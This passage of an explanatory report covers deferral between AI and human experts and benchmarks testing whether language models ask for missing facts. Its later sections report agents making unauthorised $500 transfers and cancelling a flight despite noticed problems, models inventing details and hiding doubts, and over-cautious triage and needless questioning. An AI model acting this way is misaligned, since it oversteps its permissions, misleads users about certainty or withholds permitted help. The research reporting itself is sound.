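| Who decides | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
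| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

When set to reduce false alarms, CoDoC would have produced about 200 fewer than the two readers and cut the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. The other setting would have found about 14 more cancers but caused about 250 more false alarms. The researchers still classed it as no worse on false alarms because they allowed a margin of five percentage points.

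CoDoC handed cases to the human reader more often for women over 70, although it never received their ages. The AI raised more false alarms than the human reader in this group, and CoDoC had learned to defer at the scores these women often got.

A test at an American screening centre comes closer to the problem of facts outside the model's inputs, because the radiologists there also had three-dimensional images. Compared with those radiologists, CoDoC found 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers on one setting, or cleared 3.2 points more of the healthy women on another, and needed 55% fewer human readings. It could learn at which AI scores the radiologists tended to do better, perhaps because of their extra images, but it had no information about which women's extra images showed a tumour.

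In tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial AI systems but did not improve the two most accurate ones. For those two, the researchers tried a much more flexible deferral rule and trained it on the test answers, which should have inflated its results, but it still gained almost nothing. A radiologist might have known something decisive about a particular patient, but the AI's score did not indicate which patient that was.

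All these results come from simulations based on past readings, so they can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew the AI had been unsure about every image they received.

A 2025 Dutch study of 41,469 mammograms reached similar conclusions, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The AI made the decision when its confidence was high, and two radiologists read the rest. Healthcare in Europe's *Breast cancer screening* reports that this approach found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, about the same as having two radiologists read everything. Radiologists still read 61.9% of the examinations, according to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*.

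The Dutch system measured uncertainty as the entropy of the AI's estimated probability of cancer, which is highest when that probability is 50%. Two women with the same probability therefore get the same uncertainty, even if one of them has just told the radiographer about a new lump. If the AI clears both women's images with low uncertainty, no radiologist looks at either.

In the fact-checking study described earlier, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) concluded that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. But this policy also removes people from the confident cases, where only they could notice a decisive fact missing from the AI's inputs.

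Newer deferral methods take more account of the expert. In a chest X-ray experiment in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), an ordinary system deferred at almost the same rate throughout the week, while an adapted one deferred less as the expert tired. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that can obtain extra information for the expert, such as a further test, but it chooses both the expert and the type of information before receiving that information. It could learn that asking about home access usually helps with a certain kind of patient, but it would still treat Ana and Beth alike.

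### Asking for a fact instead of a decision

Handing over a case can also waste the model's information. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has four possible answers. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely illnesses, A, B, C or D. The model can use the vital signs to narrow the illness to A or B, or to C or D. A doctor can use the patient's history to narrow it to A or C, or to B or D. Each is left with two possibilities and is right half the time, so no rule for choosing whether the model or the doctor decides can do better than 50%. If the doctor adds the finding from the history to the model's inputs, the model can identify the illness every time.

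They built a system that asks for such information and tested it on about 4,400 chest X-rays. When the simulated doctor said only whether the patient was healthy, asking was no better than deferring. When the doctor gave a probability for each of four conditions, asking improved accuracy by up to about 5%. But each probability was the share of physicians, out of at least three, who had reported that condition, so the system was getting a panel's opinion rather than one doctor's. It also asked the same questions every time and used only its own inputs to decide when to ask.

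A hospital could avoid that last problem by asking about every patient. Suppose it adds a required field, "Can the patient get into their home?", and each answer costs $1 of a nurse's time. For the 1,000 patients like Ana and Beth, the hospital spends $1,000 to find the ten who can't. Reviewing those ten costs another $300, and correcting their forecasts saves $6,000. The required field works much like one of Meehl's stop items.

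A field has to prevent about one error per 600 patients to pay for itself at these prices, so the hospital can't add one for every possible error. Staff may also pick the default answer without asking, as the doctors in Alabama did when giving reasons for overriding allergy alerts.

For rarer exceptions, the hospital could display a list of what the forecast leaves out, or prompt staff to think about what else they know. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, cite interviews with child-protection hotline workers who were unsure which facts their risk model had and wanted the software to make this clearer.

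### People use the same blend for every case

Knowing that a fact is missing from the model is not enough, because people also have to give it the right weight. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) finds that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights in every case:

final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

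Suppose a shop manager always averages an algorithm's sales forecast with their own guess. In an ordinary week, the algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas. The manager guesses 120, without knowing anything the algorithm lacks, and settles on 110. The next week, the algorithm again predicts 100, but the manager knows that a festival has ordered 100 extra umbrellas. The manager expects to sell 200 but settles on 150. The manager should have used the algorithm's forecast of 100 in the first week and their own estimate of 200 in the second.

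In an online experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products, this habit increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked reduced their errors by 34%.

An organisation can build this advice into the question it asks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, in simplified mathematical models, that this makes predictions more accurate when people's judgements contain random error. A nurse should answer "no change" for Ana, which keeps the nurse's random errors about blood tests and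 age out of Ana's forecast. For Beth, the nurse should cut the 96% to almost nothing.

### Do prompts help?

Holstein and colleagues tested prompts about the facts a model lacked on 664 people who predicted the sale prices of 24 houses. Participants saw eight facts about each house and the model's prediction. The model lacked three of these facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. One group got no prompt. Another learned at the start which facts the model lacked. A third group also got a reminder with every house, with the three facts highlighted. Everyone saw the true price after each of the first 12 houses, and the researchers measured accuracy on the other 12.

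The repeated reminders changed how people reached their predictions. Among participants with a lot of experience browsing for homes, the model's prediction and the missing facts together explained much more of their predictions with reminders than without, perhaps because without them these participants relied more on their own reading of all eight facts. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish.

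But neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy. All three groups were already better than the model by an average of almost $18,000 per house. The single prompt at the start made less experienced participants slightly worse, although this result was only just significant. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the prompt made them distrust the model without helping them correct it, which would be a form of algorithm aversion. The repeated reminders seemed to prevent this.

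The experiment was a weak test of whether people need prompts, because participants had only eight facts to read and could work out from the true prices of 12 houses that bathrooms mattered. This may be why naming the missing facts helped less here than in the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. The missing facts were also ordinary and already on the screen, so no participant had to think of asking for one, as a nurse who sees a prompt about Beth has to think of asking about the lift.

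Prompts can also encourage people to count the same evidence twice. Type of heating predicts house prices well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Other facts, such as the year of construction, presumably already reflected most of its effect. A prompt that says "the model does not know the type of heating" is true, but it can lead people to adjust the prediction too much. Participants did not make this mistake, perhaps because ten of the 12 practice houses had the same heating. The researchers could measure the overlap for house prices, but a hospital can't do that for a fact nobody has recorded. It would have to record the answers to its prompts before it could tell which ones improve the forecast.

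## Language models that ask for missing facts or decline to answer

The hospital's forecasting model could not use Beth's broken lift because it had no input for one. A language model has no fixed list of inputs, so an outside fact is one that nobody has given it. If a nurse types that Beth lives on the sixth floor and the lift is out of order, the model can take this into account. If nobody mentions the lift, the model can ask how Beth will get into her home.

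Language models often answer as if the description they received were complete. Researchers test for this by removing a necessary fact from a question and checking whether the model asks for it, declines to answer or answers anyway.

### Tests from 2024 and 2025

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give the dog. The answer is 50 mg for a 10 kg dog and 150 mg for a 30 kg dog, so the model should ask what the dog weighs. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always declined to answer one set of questions with no known answer, but they hardly ever declined to answer medical questions with patient details missing. Larger models did little better than small ones.

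Those medical questions came from *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024). In one, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, little appetite and no energy, and the model must choose the best of four drugs. Her full record also shows that she feels hopeless, has lost 8.8 pounds and drinks wine instead of eating. The model sees only the opening description, but it can question a second program that plays the patient and answers from the record.

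The models never asked questions unless the prompt offered them the chance. Even then, most asked nothing in most cases, and their accuracy fell. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 56% of the time with the full record, 46% with only the opening description and 42% when it could also ask questions. Some of its questions were repetitive or had no answer in the record, and these seem to have distracted it. When the researchers deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the dialogue as an ordinary paragraph, accuracy rose by almost six points.

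*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models can identify the missing fact when exactly one is missing. For example, a model might have to work out how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, without being told how many she started with. The model has to choose from a list the question that would provide the missing fact. The best models chose correctly for over 90% of the school mathematics problems, but none reached 50% on logic puzzles or on planning how to stack blocks. Scores on the logic puzzles hardly changed when the researchers counted only puzzles that a model could solve with all the facts. Finding the missing fact therefore seems to be a different skill from solving the problem.

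Health benchmarks have begun to test whether a model notices that key information is missing and asks for it. This is one of the seven themes in HealthBench, which scores replies in health conversations against doctors' marking criteria (*Medmarks*, 2026). The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models at the time did this unreliably.

### How models did in 2026

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on conversations rebuilt from existing medical dialogues. At each point, the model should either ask for more information, suggest care at home, recommend a routine appointment or send the patient for urgent care. The simplest example is "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented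 raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a routine appointment without asking anything first.

These figures probably understate how often the models asked questions. ChatGPT's reply to the dizzy patient began with advice to sit down, followed by a long list of reasons to call 911, and ended with several questions. The benchmark gives each reply a single label, so a reply like this can count as advice. The researchers also capped the length of replies, which may have cut off some questions at the end. But a dizzy person may stop reading before reaching the questions, so putting them last is still a fault. The researchers also didn't instruct the models to ask questions, and a prompt that did might have worked better.

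The models made very different mistakes even with the same instruction:

| Model | Failed to recommend care that the patient needed | Recommended care too early or needlessly | Missed an urgent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.5% | 56.9% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.8% | 48.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.8% | 35.0% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.7% | 14.6% | 37.3% |

A model can catch most emergencies by sending most people to a doctor. This is safer than missing them, but it does not show that the model can tell when it needs another fact.

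*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are language models that use software to carry out tasks. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one respect. The agent should go ahead with one task but stop or ask on the other, for instance because a necessary detail is missing. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

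Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On the pairs with a missing detail, Gemini scored 69% and GPT-5.5 61%. On average, the models went ahead in 81% of the tasks where they should have, but stopped in only 59% of those where they should have. Several cancelled a customer's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

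*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers gave it multiple-choice questions on 18 scientific tasks, then withdrew the data it needed. It still chose the expected answer 85% of the time, presumably because it could guess the usual result from general knowledge. When the researchers added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the model chose it in 59% of the runs with data withdrawn, but still answered the question in the rest. It never chose that option when the data were complete.

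When a language model answers from general knowledge, it is often right, so this is hard to notice. A formula does the same when it predicts that Beth will go home on time because most similar patients do.

### Why models answer anyway

Language models may guess instead of asking for a missing fact because training rewards answers. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a request for more information. If it has a 10% chance of guessing a dog's weight correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and asking earns none. If a wrong answer loses the model a point, guessing earns −0.8 points on average, so asking is better.

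Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this effect in successive versions of Tülu 3, a model whose developers published each stage of its training. Training on example answers made the model less likely to abstain when context was missing, perhaps because few of the examples had missing context. A later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention more broadly.

A second explanation is that a model trained to reason at length replaces the missing fact with an assumption. Two such models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing details and then gave a definite answer to a question that had none. Letting one of them, s1, reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions but did not make it abstain more, and on one set of problems it abstained less. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves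 Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), models rewarded for efficient reasoning became better at abstaining, which fits this explanation.

Much of the evidence suggests that the models notice the gap but do not act on it. In the AbstentionBench tests, models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) and *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) both conclude that models can recognise a defective question without saying so or asking about it. When the agents in AgentAbstain ran into a problem partway through a task and failed to stop, the problem had already appeared in the software's output 74% of the time.

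Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six openly available models. Given one complete and one incomplete mathematics problem, a detector trained on a different set of problems would pick out the incomplete one between 77% and 97% of the time. The researchers then used a detector to decide when a model should ask a simulated user for clarification. This did not reliably beat having the model answer immediately, mostly because the models used the clarification poorly.

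So a model can detect a gap and fail to act on it, ask the wrong question, or misuse the answer. These failures do not seem inevitable. In Liu and colleagues' tests, newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. Greater ability alone does not fix the problem, but some developers have evidently found ways to reduce it.

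### Checking whether the information is sufficient

An organisation can separate the decision whether to answer from the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Sufficient Context* (2024) for systems that search for documents and pass them to a language model along with the user's question. They call documents sufficient if the documents support a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The documents would be sufficient if they also said that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

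Retrieved documents can make a model overconfident. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of the questions when it had no documents but only 19% when it had some, even though many of those documents did not contain the answer. When asked only whether the information was sufficient, the same model agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

The researchers built this check into a procedure:

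1. The main model gives an answer and estimates the chance that it is right.
2. A smaller model judges whether the documents are sufficient.
3. A simple formula combines the two to estimate the risk of a wrong answer.
4. The system gives the answer if the risk is below a chosen limit, and otherwise declines.

This method raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2 to 10% in the better cases, compared with using the model's confidence alone. It made no difference in one combination of model and test. A stricter rule, declining whenever the documents were insufficient, would have discarded many correct answers, since the models were right 35% to 62% of the time without sufficient documents.

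MediQ's best system is similar, but it asks a question instead of declining. It first lists the missing facts about the patient, then rates its confidence on a five-point scale and explains the rating. If the rating is too low, it asks one question, adds the reply to its notes and rates its confidence again. With GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, which closed about half the gap between having only the opening description and having the full record. The written explanation helped it ask better questions. In one case, the system wrote that a patient had listed her medicines but not mentioned liver disease, then asked about yellowing of the skin.

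These checks work best when the gap is visible. Anyone who knows what "per kilogram" means can see that the dog's weight is missing. Beth's chart looks complete and supports a plausible answer, so a check like Joren's would probably pass it. Most of the tests remove a fact that the problem obviously needs, so good scores on them may be weak evidence that a model can handle broken-leg cases, where nobody expected the missing fact to matter.

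### Choosing the most useful question

A model that asks about everything will exhaust people, so it needs to choose. The best question is the one whose answer is most likely to change the advice for the better:

value of a question = cost of the best advice now − average cost of the best advice after the answer − cost of asking

Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot only that they feel dizzy, and 10 of them need to go to hospital at once. The chatbot can tell people to go or to wait. If a needless trip does 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 20, sending all 100 people does 90 units of harm, while telling them all to wait does 200. Without more information, the chatbot should send everyone.

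Now suppose the chatbot asks whether one side of the body is weak or speech is slurred, and 8 of the 10 people with emergencies and 2 of the other 90 say yes. It sends those 10 people, for a penalty of 2. Of the 90 who say no, 2 have emergencies, so the penalty is 40 for telling them all to wait and 88 for sending them all. The chatbot tells them to wait, so asking the question reduces the total penalty by 48, from 90 to 42.

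Suppose instead that the model asks whether people have eaten today, and that 4 of the 10 people with emergencies and 45 of the other 90 say no. The chance of an emergency is then 8% among people who haven't eaten and 12% among those who have. The answer is slightly informative, but it doesn't help with the decision, because sending everyone still gives the lower loss in both groups and the total loss is still 90.

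If asking a question subtracts 0.1 per person from its value, because some people get tired and leave, the question about weakness is worth 38 and the question about food is worth −10. Li and colleagues' QuestBench paper mentions several methods that rank questions by information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty. Information gain would give the question about food a small positive score, although no answer to it would change what the chatbot recommends.

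By the same arithmetic, a chatbot would rarely ask about lifts, because hardly any patients have a broken one and the question would usually be wasted. "Could anything stop her getting into her home or managing there?" is a better question because it can bring out many different rare facts. It still works only if somebody knows about the lift and realises that it matters.

### Prompts, training and their costs

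The easiest remedy is to tell the model when not to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote an instruction describing those situations, and it increased abstention without causing many needless refusals. They doubt that it makes models any better at reasoning about uncertainty, but that may not matter to an organisation that only wants the model to ask more questions.

Training models to ask or abstain has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which the right response was "I don't know". The models often gave more correct answers, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Pushing one of them, Mistral 3, to abstain more also reduced its correct answers. Other researchers reward models for choosing to ask, as in AskBench, which Liu and colleagues cite. *ALFA* (2025) describes training models to ask better clinical questions. Its test replaces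 only the part of the MediQ system that writes questions, so any improvement in diagnosis must come from the questions.

Asking more is not always an improvement. In CARE-Bench, when models without the extra instruction asked for information, the patient had already given enough about two-thirds of the time. With the instruction, this fell to less than a third, but the models also became less willing to recommend home care for minor problems. In AgentAbstain, only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at going ahead, and it failed to go ahead properly in almost a quarter of the tasks it should have completed.

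### When laypeople consult a chatbot

A model's questions matter most when the user can't tell which facts are important. In a 2026 poll cited by Hua and colleagues, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, many of them before deciding whether to see a doctor. Doctors rely heavily on questions at this stage. In an old outpatient study described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the referral letter and the doctor's interview were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

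Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what kind of care each case called for. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and others used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and less often than participants in the other group.

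Missing facts were part of the reason. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and 16 began with an incomplete description. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

But missing facts can't explain most of the loss. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario, and incomplete descriptions probably account for much of that difference. The other 34 points or more were lost because users left a relevant condition out of their final answers after the model had named it. A model that asked perfect questions would still need to make its conclusion clear. The models also dated from 2024, and the participants read about symptoms rather than having them.

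People may also tell a chatbot things that mislead it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency in more than half of clear emergencies. In borderline cases, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, the odds of a change in its advice were about 12 times as high, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 37. Most changes were towards less urgent care, which is worrying. A formula with fixed inputs would have ignored the relatives, but a language model that can take Beth's lift into account can also be swayed by a brother-in-law's opinion that the chest pain is only indigestion.

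Simulated patients are a poor substitute for people in such tests. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and the simulated results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) suggests that automated tests may overestimate how much models help, because the tests assume users know what to mention.

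Simulations can also replace missing facts with false ones. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a simulated patient answered "no" whenever the medical record did not mention a symptom, and 78% of its replies to one triage tool were negative. Nobody could tell how many of those symptoms the real patients had denied and how many they had never been asked about. The fault that replaced true values with zeros in Allegheny County's child-protection tool had a similar effect.

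Real patients seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 of 114 patients completed an interview with a chatbot called AMIE before an urgent-care appointment. But they were younger than the clinic's usual patients, and an interview can be completed without bringing out the decisive fact.

### Benefit, insurance and credit files

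None of these tests focuses on benefit claims, insurance files or loan applications, so they don't show how often a model would ask for a fact missing from such a file. The closest evidence concerns people who handle legal problems without a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that these people may leave out a fact because they don't know it matters. It cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which models given incomplete requests silently made up the missing details 41.1% of the time.

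A model that can also act on a file could do more damage. In a simulated task in AgentAbstain, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a required verification tool was missing but still made unauthorised $500 transfers. A model that handled claims this way might note that a doctor's letter was missing and refuse the claim without asking for the letter.

A lender or insurer could use its own past cases to test whether a language model asks for missing facts. It could take files like Maria's, where a new job contract changed the right decision, delete every mention of the contract, and count how often the model asks whether the applicant's income is about to change. It should also include ordinary files, to count how often the model delays a simple application with questions that don't affect the decision.
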